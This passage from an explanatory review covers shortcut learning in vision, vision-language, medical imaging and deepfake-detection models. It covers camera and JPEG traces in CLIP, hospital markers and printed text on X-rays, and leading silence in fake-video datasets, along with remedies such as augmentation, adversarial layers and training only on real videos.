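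- A random sample had a V of 0.255.
- For the stronger set, they kept only the 40 most common topics for each combination of settings, which raised V to 0.396.
- For the weaker set, they evened out the topics within each combination, which lowered V to 0.166.

They trained a network on each set with CLIP's loss. To test its sensitivity to cameras, they gave it a picture and had it search for another of the same subject taken with a different type of camera, such as a smartphone instead of a digital camera. The wrong pictures in the search came either from the same type of camera as the original or from the other type. If the network ignores traces of the camera, this choice should make no difference to its results.

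The network trained on the stronger set was the most affected by camera type and the worst at recognising objects. The one trained on the weaker set was the best at recognising objects and usually the least affected by camera type. It was less clear whether a stronger association also made camera settings easier to predict from the representation. These sets are tiny compared with CLIP's 400 million pairs, but the results held for three network designs. They show that an association already present in web data can affect training.

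#### Two ways to reduce the effect

The simplest remedy is augmentation, which means randomly altering pictures during training. Stojnić and colleagues changed the colours, blurred the pictures and turned some grey. DINOv2 had been trained with the same alterations, which may help explain why it is among the least sensitive encoders.

The other remedy is applied to a trained model and, like Minderer and colleagues' lens, is adversarial. A simple classifier learns to identify the JPEG setting from the representation, and a new layer learns to change the representation so that the classifier fails, while keeping it close to the original. Training alternates between the classifier and the new layer, and the rest of the model stays fixed.

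The table shows results for a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet. The last three columns give the percentage-point difference in accuracy between cases where the trace points to the right answer and cases where it points to a wrong one.

| Version | Objects recognised | JPEG setting identified (chance: 17%) | Effect of JPEG | Effect of resizing | Effect of camera type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
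| Standard training | 78.2% | 37.3% | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Augmentation | 77.3% | 30.7% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Adversarial layer | 77.2% | 31.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Both | 76.5% | 24.7% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

Together, the remedies removed most of the effect of JPEG and resizing and about half of the effect of camera type, but lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. The adversarial layer was trained only on JPEG settings but also reduced the effects of resizing and camera type. This is encouraging because earlier work on visible shortcuts found that suppressing one could strengthen others.

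Augmentation also raised accuracy on unusual pictures, from 34.5% to 37.7% on artworks and other depictions, and from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches. Part of this gain may have a simpler explanation, since training on grey pictures should improve accuracy on sketches anyway. The adversarial layer often improved accuracy on unusual pictures too, mostly for CLIP and other sensitive encoders, but it sometimes lowered DINOv2's accuracy.

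The problem persisted when the researchers trained a network on artificial pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion, all compressed in the same way. A classifier could still identify JPEG settings from the network's representation 29.9% of the time. The generator had probably learned to imitate the traces in its own training pictures.

### A number in both picture and caption

Camera traces only narrow down the possible captions. In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a shortcut identifies every image-caption pair exactly. They placed a unique number in handwritten digits at the top of each image and added the same number to the end of its captions. This is an extreme form of parrot caption, since the number is unrelated to the scene.

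They took CLIP, which had already learned from 400 million pairs, and trained it further on the numbered pairs. They also trained a smaller model, VSE++, from scratch. With numbers in the test pictures and captions, both models matched every pair correctly. The table shows how often each model ranked a correct caption first when the test had no numbers. Flickr30k and COCO are two collections of photographs in which each photograph has five captions.

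| Model and collection | Trained without numbers | Trained with numbers | With numbers and caption reconstruction | With numbers and feature modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 86.9% | 57.2% | 64.0% | 73.8% |
| CLIP, COCO | 63.8% | 13.6% | 18.9% | 23.4% |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 52.6% | 0.1% | 24.7% | 0.0% |
| VSE++, COCO | 42.2% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |

VSE++ learned almost nothing except the numbers. CLIP kept some of its earlier abilities but did worse than before the additional training, so the shortcut had displaced features CLIP already had. When Bleeker and colleagues put numbers in only the pictures or only the captions, where they are useless for matching, CLIP's scores did not fall, so the numbers did not cause the drop by cluttering the pictures.

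The last two columns show two attempted remedies. Caption reconstruction requires the caption's representation to preserve enough meaning to predict how a separate language model represents the same caption. Feature modification, a method from Robinson and colleagues, weakens whatever features the model currently uses to tell pairs apart, so it has to find others. Feature modification worked better for CLIP, perhaps because CLIP already had other features to use, but it did nothing for VSE++. Neither remedy came close to undoing the damage on COCO.

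### Birds on the wrong background

Backgrounds can mislead CLIP, as pasture can mislead a cow classifier, even though captions often don't mention the background. *SAGE* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a waterbird on land, which CLIP may mistake for a landbird.

The usual test is Waterbirds, a set of pictures that combines two kinds of bird with two kinds of background. Ye and colleagues found that one CLIP model was right 88.7% of the time on average but only 41.0% of the time on the worst of the four combinations. A larger CLIP model did about as well on average (88.6%) but worse on its worst combination (27.6%). Guessing would give 50%, so on those pictures the background often influenced the models' answers more than the bird did.

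The remedy requires no training. For each picture, it tries several wordings of the category sentences and uses those that give the largest gap between the best and worst match. This improved accuracy on several datasets, but a large gap can also come from a confident mistake, so the method can't guarantee that the model relies on the bird.

Larger vision-language models also infer objects from their surroundings. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that when an object was missing from a picture but its usual context remained, the original model wrongly said the object was there in 56% to 65% of cases. The error rate was just as high when software had filled the hole left by the removed object with plausible background, hiding a shape that might have given the object away.

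Further training reduced these errors to between 12% and 23%. It rewarded correct answers about visible objects and penalised the model for reporting objects from context alone. The same approach raised CLIP's accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group from 44.9% to 79.6% without lowering its average accuracy. However, the training examples came from the same kinds of edited pictures as the test, so the improvement may be smaller on other images.

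All of these tests start with a suspected cue. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looks for unexpected ones in CLIP, SigLIP and AIMv2. A captioning model describes every picture in a collection, and a language model lists what the descriptions mention. The method then checks which items are more common among the pictures that best match a query than in the whole collection. For example, in a search of a collection of faces for "person" with AIMv2, the share of smiling people was 12 percentage points higher in the top results than in the whole collection, and the share of Asian women was 19 points higher.

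The captioning model makes mistakes, but Parent and colleagues show that these need not reverse the result. If it mentions an item in a share α of the pictures that contain it and a share β of those that don't, then on average:

observed difference = (α − β) × true difference

The direction is therefore right as long as α is larger than β. If α = 0.7 and β = 0.1, a true difference of 20 points would appear as 12. This assumes that the error rates are the same among the top results as in the whole collection. If the captioning model and the encoder had learned the same association from web captions, such as between smiling and certain settings, the method could show a difference that doesn't exist. Two other captioning models gave similar results, but they also learned largely from pictures and text on the web.

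## Medical images and the text that accompanies them

Labelling a chest X-ray takes a radiologist's time, whereas anyone can label a photograph of a dog. Simionescu (2025), in *Multitask Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning for Medical Images*, describes large labelled collections of scans as expensive and slow to obtain, and privacy rules restrict them further. But radiologists already write reports on scans as part of ordinary care, and medical journals print scans with captions. Researchers have therefore adapted CLIP's method to medicine.

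### Captions from journals and reports from hospitals

*Does CLIP Benefit Visual Question Answering in the Medical Domain* (Eslami, de Melo and Meinel, 2021) introduced PubMedCLIP, a version of OpenAI's CLIP further trained on ROCO, a collection of captioned images from medical articles. ROCO has about 82,000 images, 65,000 of them for training, according to *Increasing Textual Context Size Boosts Medical Image-Text Matching* (2023). The images include ultrasound, mammograms, MRI and X-rays, and show body parts from teeth to feet. The captions average 20 words.

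Each training batch had 64 pairs, so six bits of information can be enough to pick out the right caption. The type of scan and the part of the body probably supply several of those bits without the model recognising any disease. Eslami and colleagues tested PubMedCLIP as the image encoder in systems that answer questions about scans. In one system, it raised accuracy on a set of radiology questions from 60.8% to 66.5%. Ordinary CLIP reached 65.4%, so training on medical captions added only about one percentage point.

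Other models learn from hospital reports. The public MIMIC-CXR collection has chest X-rays and reports from 227,835 examinations. In *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, Palepu and Beam (2022) trained a model on it in a typical way. They used a program to extract the radiologist's findings and overall impression from each report, then trained the model to match this text to the X-ray, as CLIP does with captions. To test for a disease, they averaged the representations of 50 reports on patients with only that disease, then measured how close a new X-ray's representation was to the average.

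Two patients with healthy lungs may have almost identical reports, but the loss treats each report as wrong for the other patient's X-ray. As with two cows in one batch, the model can then lower the loss only by using incidental details. This problem is rarer with web captions. MedCLIP, another chest X-ray model, uses a medical dictionary to calculate how similar an image and a text should be (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026, *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*). It learns to reproduce these similarities, so training puts less pressure on it to distinguish two patients with the same diagnosis.

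### Hospital markers in models trained on labels

Research on X-ray models trained with labels had already shown that a model can easily use a scan's origin instead of its medical content. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) combined X-rays from two hospital systems. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

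The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than one without it. Random guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on X-rays from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new X-rays from them, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Ranking patients only by hospital gave 0.861. When they tested the network on each hospital separately, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, it scored 0.805 and 0.733.

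Another network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the images from these two hospitals. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark the patient's left or right side. Most regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify its origin, so cropping out the token would not have hidden it.

Zech and colleagues also changed the strength of the shortcut directly. They drew training sets of equal size with the same overall rate of pneumonia, but divided the cases differently between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When almost all cases came from Mount Sinai, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

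COVID-19 detectors had the same problem. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) found that recent detectors relied on confounding factors and failed in new hospitals. These factors included text markers on the X-rays, according to the Allen School (2021), the computer science school where the researchers worked. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee also warned that doing well on outside data doesn't prove that a model relies on signs of the disease, since a new hospital may share some of the original hospital's practices. In Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Janizek says that collecting better data had "a very sizable impact".

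### A COVID-19 classifier built on PubMedCLIP

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, a preprint of a study later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) tested PubMedCLIP, which learned from captions instead of diagnoses, on COVID-19. Their test bears on whether learning from captions avoids this problem. They write in the main text that PubMedCLIP learned from a very large collection of X-rays, but in the methods section they name the ROCO dataset, in agreement with Eslami and colleagues.

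The researchers built their dataset the way others had early in the pandemic, when scans of infected patients were scarce and had to be combined with older collections. All the X-rays of infected patients came from a varied public collection on GitHub, which also included some of uninfected patients. Most of the X-rays of uninfected patients came from an NIH collection that predates the pandemic.

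| Source | Training scans | Test scans |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub, infected | 272 | 70 |
| GitHub, not infected | 168 | 25 |
| NIH, not infected | 2,552 | 45 |

Kauffmann and colleagues left PubMedCLIP unchanged and trained a simple classifier on its representations. The classifier's accuracy, averaged over infected and uninfected patients, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH scan correctly, but on the GitHub scans its accuracy by the same measure was 75.2%, and it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the uninfected patients.

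That is 10 of 25 scans, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 59%. Still, the overall score was clearly a poor guide, because a rule that calls every GitHub scan infected and every NIH scan healthy, using no information about the lungs, would have scored 82.1% overall and 50% on the GitHub scans.

### Tracing similarity to pairs of regions

To find out what PubMedCLIP had used, Kauffmann and colleagues applied BiLRP, a method that explains why a model treats two images as similar. It works backwards from the similarity score:

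1. Multiply the two representations number by number and add up the products. The total is the similarity.
2. For each number in a representation, go back through the network layer by layer. At each layer, divide the number among the units that produced it, in proportion to their contributions, until every part of the image has a share.
3. For each position in the representations, multiply the share of every region in one image by the share of every region in the other.
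4. Add these products over all positions. Each pair of regions now has a score for how much it contributed to the similarity.

Suppose scan A has the representation (3, 1) and scan B has (4, 1), so their similarity is 3 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 13. Of A's 3, printed text contributed 2 and the lungs 1. Of B's 4, text contributed 3 and the lungs 1. The second number comes entirely from the lungs in both scans. The pairs then score as follows:

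| | Text in B | Lungs in B |
|---|---|---|
| Text in A | 2 × 3 + 0 × 0 = 6 | 2 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 2 |
| Lungs in A | 1 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 3 | 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2 |

The four scores add up to 13, and the largest comes from text paired with text. Kauffmann and colleagues found this pattern in real scans of infected patients, where PubMedCLIP treated two scans as similar largely because both had text printed on them. PubMedCLIP inherited this behavior from CLIP, according to *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an account from the researchers' institute, BIFOLD.

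The classifier also used printed marks, especially those in the upper right corner, as evidence against COVID-19. This could explain the false alarms, because the X-rays of uninfected GitHub patients had different marks from the NIH X-rays that made up most of the healthy training examples. BiLRP can reveal such a shortcut without anyone suspecting text beforehand or knowing where a scan came from. But it only shows how the network computed its score. Kauffmann and colleagues did not erase the text and run the classifier again to check whether the text caused all the errors. Zech and colleagues' results make it likely that other differences between the collections account for some of them.

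### Logos on trucks and people holding fish

The researchers did run an intervention test on ordinary photographs. They trained classifiers on several encoders to distinguish eight kinds of truck. BiLRP suggested that CLIP matched pictures of garbage trucks by a text logo in the lower left corner, so they added a similar logo to every test picture. CLIP's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, and in 55.1% of its errors it now mistook another kind of truck for a garbage truck. For the other encoders, that share was below 15%.

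In images of 16 kinds of fish, BiLRP showed that the encoders responded to the people holding the fish. CLIP used mainly faces, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins used bodies. Barlow Twins, like SimCLR, learns to match altered crops of the same picture, and a person who appears in both crops is enough to match them. The table compares these encoders with a network trained on ImageNet's labels.

| Encoder | Trucks | Trucks with added logo | Fish | Fish with people | Fish without people |
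|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% | 82.5% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% | 81.1% |
| Trained on labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% | 81.9% |

The researchers weighted the species in the pictures with people so that a person was no longer a clue to the kind of fish. Barlow Twins then lost 7.5 points. The accuracy figures are less clear for the other networks, which did no worse with people than without. The types of error provide further evidence. In more than 70% of their errors on pictures with people, SimCLR and Barlow Twins predicted one of the six species that people most often hold in the original photographs, compared with 55.4% for the label-trained network.

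To correct CLIP, Kauffmann and colleagues removed the feature maps in an early layer that were most sensitive to text. A feature map records where in a picture the network detects a particular pattern. Removing five of them raised accuracy with the logo from 80.5% to 85.0% and left accuracy on the original pictures almost unchanged, at 85.2%. Removing 20 lowered both scores to 81.2%, so the extra maps must also have carried useful information. Kauffmann and colleagues did not try this on PubMedCLIP, where it might reduce the false alarms for COVID-19, but a classifier could still use other traces of a scan's origin.

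They also found a shortcut in factory inspection, where a program looks for defects by comparing a product with pictures of flawless ones. Switching to a better method of shrinking the pictures raised the share of missed defects from 4% to 26%. The program had partly relied on fine noise, which the better method removed. Blurring every picture in both training and testing largely restored its performance.

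### Are reports better teachers than labels?

Palepu and Beam compared the two directly, using a shortcut they planted. They assigned a symbol to each of five conditions, such as an enlarged heart, and stamped symbols on 90% of the training X-rays. On 90% of the stamped images, the symbols showed the conditions the patient had, and on the rest they showed the conditions the patient did not have.

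One network learned to predict the five labels from these images, and another learned to match the images to their reports. The researchers then trained both further on a small set of labelled X-rays without symbols. They tested the networks on 234 X-rays under three conditions, with no symbols, with each condition's symbol only on X-rays of patients who had it, and with the symbol only on X-rays of patients who didn't. The table gives the average AUC.

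| Training | No symbols | Symbols on patients with the condition | Symbols on patients without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| Reports | 0.686 | 0.946 | 0.165 |
| Labels, then clean X-rays | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
| Reports, then clean X-rays | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |

An AUC of 0.165 is far below chance, so the report-trained network had also learned the shortcut. The two networks differed greatly only after the clean training, when the report-trained network's AUC with misleading symbols rose to 0.648 and the label-trained network's stayed near zero. Palepu and Beam's explanation is that a report describes much more than a yes-or-no label, so an image encoder has to learn more than the symbol to match the report.

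Part of the difference may come from the setup of the clean training. The label-trained network kept its final layer, which already connected each symbol to a diagnosis, and training on X-rays without symbols would have done little to break that connection. The report-trained network received a new final layer without that connection. Giving both networks a new layer would have separated this effect from the effect of the reports. Among networks never trained on the symbols, the report-trained one scored lower after further training, at 0.812 compared with 0.867 for the label-trained one.

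These results are compatible with Kauffmann and colleagues' because training on reports can make a network depend less on a shortcut than training on labels does, without removing the dependence. Kauffmann and colleagues also had no label-trained network for comparison in their COVID-19 test. The accompanying text matters too. PubMedCLIP started from CLIP, whose training on web captions had rewarded reading text in images. Palepu and Beam's image encoder started from training on ImageNet labels, and their reports did not mention the symbols they had added to the images.

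The data for the final classifier also differed. The symbols did not help the network classify Palepu and Beam's clean X-rays, whereas in the COVID-19 data the source of a scan strongly predicted the diagnosis. A shortcut in a representation may do little harm until it helps a classifier fit the data for a later task.

### Chest drains and swapped X-rays

Tests from 2025 and 2026 found further shortcuts in medical models that learn from text. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six models on pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube visible on the X-ray. Five models detected the condition better in patients with a drain, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, performed poorly overall.

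This shortcut may work in every hospital, because doctors everywhere use drains. But as Zech and colleagues pointed out in 2018, a model that relies on drains could miss untreated patients in an emergency department, who most need a diagnosis.

Pedersen and colleagues found a smaller gap when they trained a simple classifier on MedCLIP's representations. Its AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, compared with 0.940 and 0.770 for an earlier label-trained network that they cite. The smaller gap fits Palepu and Beam's result, although MedCLIP and the earlier network differ in more than their training signal. The drain labels were also unreliable. Software had labeled the images of patients without pneumothorax, and when Pedersen and colleagues inspected five of these images, they found drains in three that the software had marked as having none.

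Medical chatbots can have a more basic problem, which is that they hardly use the X-ray. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked open models 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. For questions about whether a finding was present, they then swapped the X-ray for another patient's and repeated the question. A correct answer should stay the same if both patients have the finding or both lack it, and change if only one has it.

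| Model | Accuracy on all questions | Correct answers changed, same status | Correct answers changed, opposite status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
| MedGemma-27B, text only | 55.3% | 0% | 0% |

LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question. Mistral's answers changed about as often when the finding stayed the same as when it changed, so the changes had little to do with the finding. The other three models with image input did use the X-ray, but about half of their correct answers stayed the same when they should have changed.

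The text-only model beat two models that were given the X-rays. In one group of questions, the finding was present in every case, and the text-only model scored 91.8%, higher than any model that used the image, because it nearly always answered "yes". On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%.

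## Detecting faked video with and without labels

PubMedCLIP's COVID-19 classifier went wrong partly because most of the healthy patients' X-rays came from a different collection than the infected patients'. Deepfake datasets have a similar weakness. Deepfakes are videos in which software has replaced someone's face or voice, and the fakes in these datasets are processed with software that isn't used on the real videos. A detector trained on labelled examples can learn any trace this processing leaves, even one that has nothing to do with faces or voices. In the case below, the labelled data contained such a shortcut, and researchers largely avoided it by training on a natural signal, the match between speech and lip movements.

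### Thirty milliseconds of silence

*Circumventing shortcuts in audio-visual deepfake detection datasets with unsupervised learning* (Smeu, Boldisor and colleagues, 2024) examined two widely used datasets, both built from celebrity videos on YouTube. FakeAVCeleb has 500 real videos and 19,500 fakes. AV-Deepfake1M has over a million videos, and its fakes are harder to spot because they differ from the originals in only a few words. ChatGPT changed the transcript, and other programs generated speech and lip movements for the new words.

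In both datasets, the real videos begin with faint background noise, while videos with both fake sound and fake pictures begin with 25 to 30 milliseconds of silence. Smeu and colleagues made a rule based only on how long the sound stays below a very low volume. The rule's AUC, the measure used in the X-ray studies, was over 98% on both datasets, while guessing would score 50%.

They suspect the generated soundtracks were slightly shorter than the videos, which left a gap at the start. In FakeAVCeleb, the rule scored 100% on videos where only the sound was fake, but 62.4% on videos where only the picture was fake. Klemt, Segna and Rohrbach (2025), in *DeepFake Doctor*, also found the silence in every kind of FakeAVCeleb video with generated sound.

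To see whether detectors relied on the silence, Smeu and colleagues cut it from the test videos and reran the detectors without retraining. The table gives the AUC for telling real videos from those with both fake sound and fake pictures.

| Detector | FakeAVCeleb | Trimmed | AV-Deepfake1M | Trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence rule | 98.4% | 54.8% | 98.2% | 50.6% |
| RawNet2 | 99.9% | 97.3% | 99.9% | 88.1% |
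| MDS | 90.4% | 73.8% | 99.2% | 54.9% |
| AVAD | 95.2% | 95.2% | 52.9% | 52.9% |

MDS learns from labelled videos to measure the mismatch between sound and picture. On AV-Deepfake1M, it seems to have learned little except the silence at the start of the fakes, while RawNet2, which analyses only the sound, must also have learned other signs of generated speech. RawNet2's high score on FakeAVCeleb after the start is trimmed may instead come from silence at the end of the fakes. That silence alone gives an AUC of over 99%.

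AVAD, from *Self-Supervised Video Forensics by Audio-Visual Anomaly Detection* (Feng, Chen and Owens, 2023), learns only from real videos. It estimates how far sound and picture are out of step at each moment, then checks whether that pattern is typical of real video. Trimming had no effect on it, but on AV-Deepfake1M it was barely better than guessing even before trimming.

Testing a detector on a second dataset normally helps to expose a shortcut, but FakeAVCeleb and AV-Deepfake1M share the same one. Boldisor, Smeu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Investigating self-supervised representations for audio-visual deepfake detection*, using a network with random weights, which had learned nothing about speech. They trained only a simple classifier on the network's output for the sound in FakeAVCeleb, and it scored 92.0% on AV-Deepfake1M. The same experiment with a random network for pictures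 gave 49.3%.

### How AVH-Align compares speech with lips

As an alternative to labels, Smeu and colleagues developed AVH-Align, which learns from real videos how speech and lip movements line up. It works in four steps:

1. An existing network called AV-HuBERT processes the lips and the sound separately. For each, it produces a list of 1,024 numbers 25 times a second.
2. A small new network, Φ, takes the list for one moment of sound and the list for one video frame, and returns a score for how well they fit.
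3. During training, Φ learns to give each moment of sound a higher score with its own frame than with about 30 neighbouring frames.
4. To test a new video, the detector scores every moment of sound with its own frame and combines the scores into one measure of misalignment.

The third step uses the contrastive loss, with Φ's score as the measure of similarity. In the audio-visual correspondence task, the wrong partners came from other videos. Here they come from about a second of the same video, so they share the speaker, the camera and the microphone. A constant hum therefore can't help the network find the right frame.

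The fourth step computes

misalignment = log Σᵢ exp(−Φ(aᵢ, vᵢ))

where aᵢ is the sound at moment i and vᵢ is the frame at that moment. This measure depends mostly on the worst moments. For four moments with a fit of 0, the result is log 4, or 1.39. If the fit at one of them drops to −5, the result rises to 5.02. This suits AV-Deepfake1M, where a fake may differ from the original for only a fraction of a second. Taking a plain average lowered the AUC there from 85.9% to 76.8%, but raised it from 94.6% to 97.4% on FakeAVCeleb, where the faking usually runs through the whole video.

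AVH-Align was trained on 45,000 real videos and no fakes. It benefited from some human labels because AV-HuBERT had been further trained to read lips, but none of those labels indicated whether a video was fake.

### Results with and without labels

For comparison, Smeu and colleagues trained the same small network on videos labelled real or fake. The table covers all types of fake, so AVAD's scores differ from those above. SpeechForensics is another detector that learns only from real videos.

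| Detector | Training videos | FakeAVCeleb | Trimmed | AV-Deepfake1M | Trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVH-Align | Real only | 94.6% | 94.6% | 85.9% | 83.5% |
| SpeechForensics | Real only | 98.8% | 98.8% | 68.8% | 68.2% |
| AVAD | Real only | 84.5% | 84.7% | 54.3% | 54.3% |
| Labelled version | FakeAVCeleb | 99.2% | 99.2% | 69.0% | 63.6% |
| Labelled version | AV-Deepfake1M | 77.5% | 70.8% | 100.0% | 83.1% |

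Trimming AV-Deepfake1M lowered AVH-Align's score by 2.4 points and the score of the version trained on that dataset's labels by 16.9. In the examples that Smeu and colleagues plotted, the version trained on labels always marked the first frame as fake and gave the altered words a much lower score. But AVH-Align's advantage was mainly in robustness. The two versions scored almost the same on AV-Deepfake1M after trimming, and on FakeAVCeleb, both SpeechForensics and the version trained on FakeAVCeleb's labels did better than AVH-Align.

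AVH-Align also depends heavily on the quality of AV-HuBERT's representation. Its AUC on AV-Deepfake1M fell to 60.3% when it used a version of AV-HuBERT trained on a smaller dataset.

The trimming test is somewhat unfair to the labelled version, which was trained on untrimmed videos and then tested without its main cue. In *Generalizing Video DeepFake Detection by Self-generated Audio-visual Pseudo-fakes*, Wei and Li (2026) trimmed the training videos as well. When trained on AV-Deepfake1M, the labelled version then scored 99.2% on that dataset and 94.7% on FakeAVCeleb, which matches AVH-Align. When trained on FakeAVCeleb, it scored only 57.7% on AV-Deepfake1M. Labels can therefore work very well once someone has found and removed a shortcut, but they don't guarantee that a detector will recognise other kinds of fake.

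### The opposite pattern in recorded speech

Silence was already a known shortcut in ASVspoof 2019, a standard dataset for detecting fake speech, but there the real recordings have more of it than the fake ones. Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, explain that developers usually trim silence from the recordings used to train speech generators, so the generators produce little of it. The silence in FakeAVCeleb would therefore mislead a detector that learned from ASVspoof to treat silence as a sign of real speech.

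Müller and colleagues measured detectors by their equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes a detector accepts equals the share of real recordings it rejects. Guessing gives 50%. A small network that received only the length of the opening silence reached 15.1%. RawNet2's error rate was 3.6% when trained on the original recordings and 15.5% when trained on recordings with the silence trimmed. Trimming only the test recordings raised another network's error rate from 7.4% to 35.3%.

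Müller and colleagues point out that silence can be legitimate evidence. A real recording of silence contains faint room and microphone noise, which a generator may fail to imitate. They object to the uneven lengths of the silences, which reflect how people prepared the recordings.

Representations learned without labels also contain this cue. In *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, Elabid and Arar (2026) studied WavLM Base, a speech network trained on unlabelled recordings. They left the network unchanged and trained a small classifier on each of its 12 layers, using ASVspoof's labels. When they trimmed silence from only the test recordings, the error rate rose at every layer, by 6.3 to 19.9 points.

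Researchers use such comparisons to find which layers hold the evidence of faking. Elabid and Arar found that trimming silence from both the training and test recordings changed the layer ranking, mostly by lowering the first two layers. Some earlier rankings may therefore partly reflect how well each layer represents silence. The best layer stayed the same unless they trimmed so strictly that they may also have removed quiet speech.

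They also found a possible source of new shortcuts. Programs often add zeros to short recordings to make them all the same length. In WavLM Base, this changes the representation of the speech itself, because the first layer adjusts its output using averages over the whole recording. The usual method for making the network ignore the added zeros did not fully prevent this, so the representation can still depend on the number of zeros added.

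Removing silence from the training data sometimes helps detectors outside the laboratory. On web recordings of public figures, classifiers on three of WavLM's middle layers made fewer errors after training on trimmed speech, even when the test recordings were untrimmed. Another option is to start each training clip at a random point. Klemt and colleagues found that such choices strongly affect how much a detector relies on the opening silence.

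### Shortcuts that remain without fake training videos

A model trained only on real videos to align sound and picture can't learn what the fakes in a dataset have in common. But the test videos still contain those shared traces, and the model may react to them because they are unusual. Smeu and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that this training removes the risk of relying on biases peculiar to a dataset.

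Boldisor and colleagues' experiments with random networks help to separate these cases. The experiments tested two methods that learn from real videos. One, from AVH-Align, matches sound to lips. The other predicts each moment of a video from the moments before it and treats a large error as a sign of faking. The table shows each method's AUC when it used the output of random networks, which contains no learned information about speech or lips.

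| Method | FakeAVCeleb | AV-Deepfake1M |
|---|---|---|
| Matching sound to lips | 50.3% | 50.0% |
| Predicting the next moment | 75.4% | 64.4% |

Matching fell to chance, as it should, but prediction did not, so it was probably relying on some simple difference between real and fake files. That difference could be silence at the start, since a model trained only on videos with a noisy start may predict a silent one badly. Boldisor and colleagues did not isolate the cause.

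Matching methods can also rely on shortcuts. When Boldisor and colleagues combined Wav2Vec2, a speech network, with CLIP, the matching method scored 21.7% on FakeAVCeleb. A score so far below 50% means that it tended to rate real videos as worse matched than fakes. CLIP analyses single images and wasn't trained to follow lips, so the score must have depended on something other than lip movements.

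AVH-Align sometimes reports poor alignment in unaltered parts of a fake. Smeu and colleagues attribute this to the editing process, which separates the sound from the picture and can leave them slightly out of sync when rejoining them. Some of AVH-Align's success may therefore come from detecting that someone had processed the file. That cue would not help against a forger who rejoined the sound and picture more carefully, and it could cause false alarms on genuine videos edited in a similar way.

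### Fakes in sync and real videos out of sync

Alignment is itself a proxy for whether someone has faked the video, since a fake can be well synchronised. *SAVe* (Shahzad, Hashmi and colleagues, 2026) used AVH-Align's method as one component of a larger detector and tested that component on each kind of fake in FakeAVCeleb. The last column shows the component's AUC after training on real videos from a different dataset.

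| Kind of fake | Trained on FakeAVCeleb's real videos | Trained on other real videos |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned voice over a real video | 99% | 94% |
| Lips altered by Wav2Lip | 96% | 89% |
| Face replaced by FaceSwap | 86% | 69% |

A face swap changes the speaker's face but largely keeps the original lip movements, so it leaves less misalignment to detect. The quality of the real training videos also affects detection. When Shahzad and colleagues trained on heavily compressed videos from the other dataset, the AUC on all of FakeAVCeleb fell from 85% to 66%.

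AVH-Align fails most clearly on TalkingHeadBench, which contains fakes from newer video generators. Wei and Li found that it scored 28.5% there, which means that the fakes generally appeared better aligned than the real videos. They attribute the score to the fakes' slight misalignment, but that would only explain a score near 50%. The fakes may have appeared better aligned because some generators create lip movements directly from the sound, while real recordings contain delays, mumbling and partly hidden mouths.

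Dubbing should cause the opposite error. In a badly dubbed interview, the speaker and the pictures are real, but the lips don't match the words, so AVH-Align should rate the video as likely fake. This is an inference from how the method works, which the studies discussed here did not test directly. Recognising a dubbed video as genuine would require information that alignment doesn't provide, such as where the new soundtrack came from.

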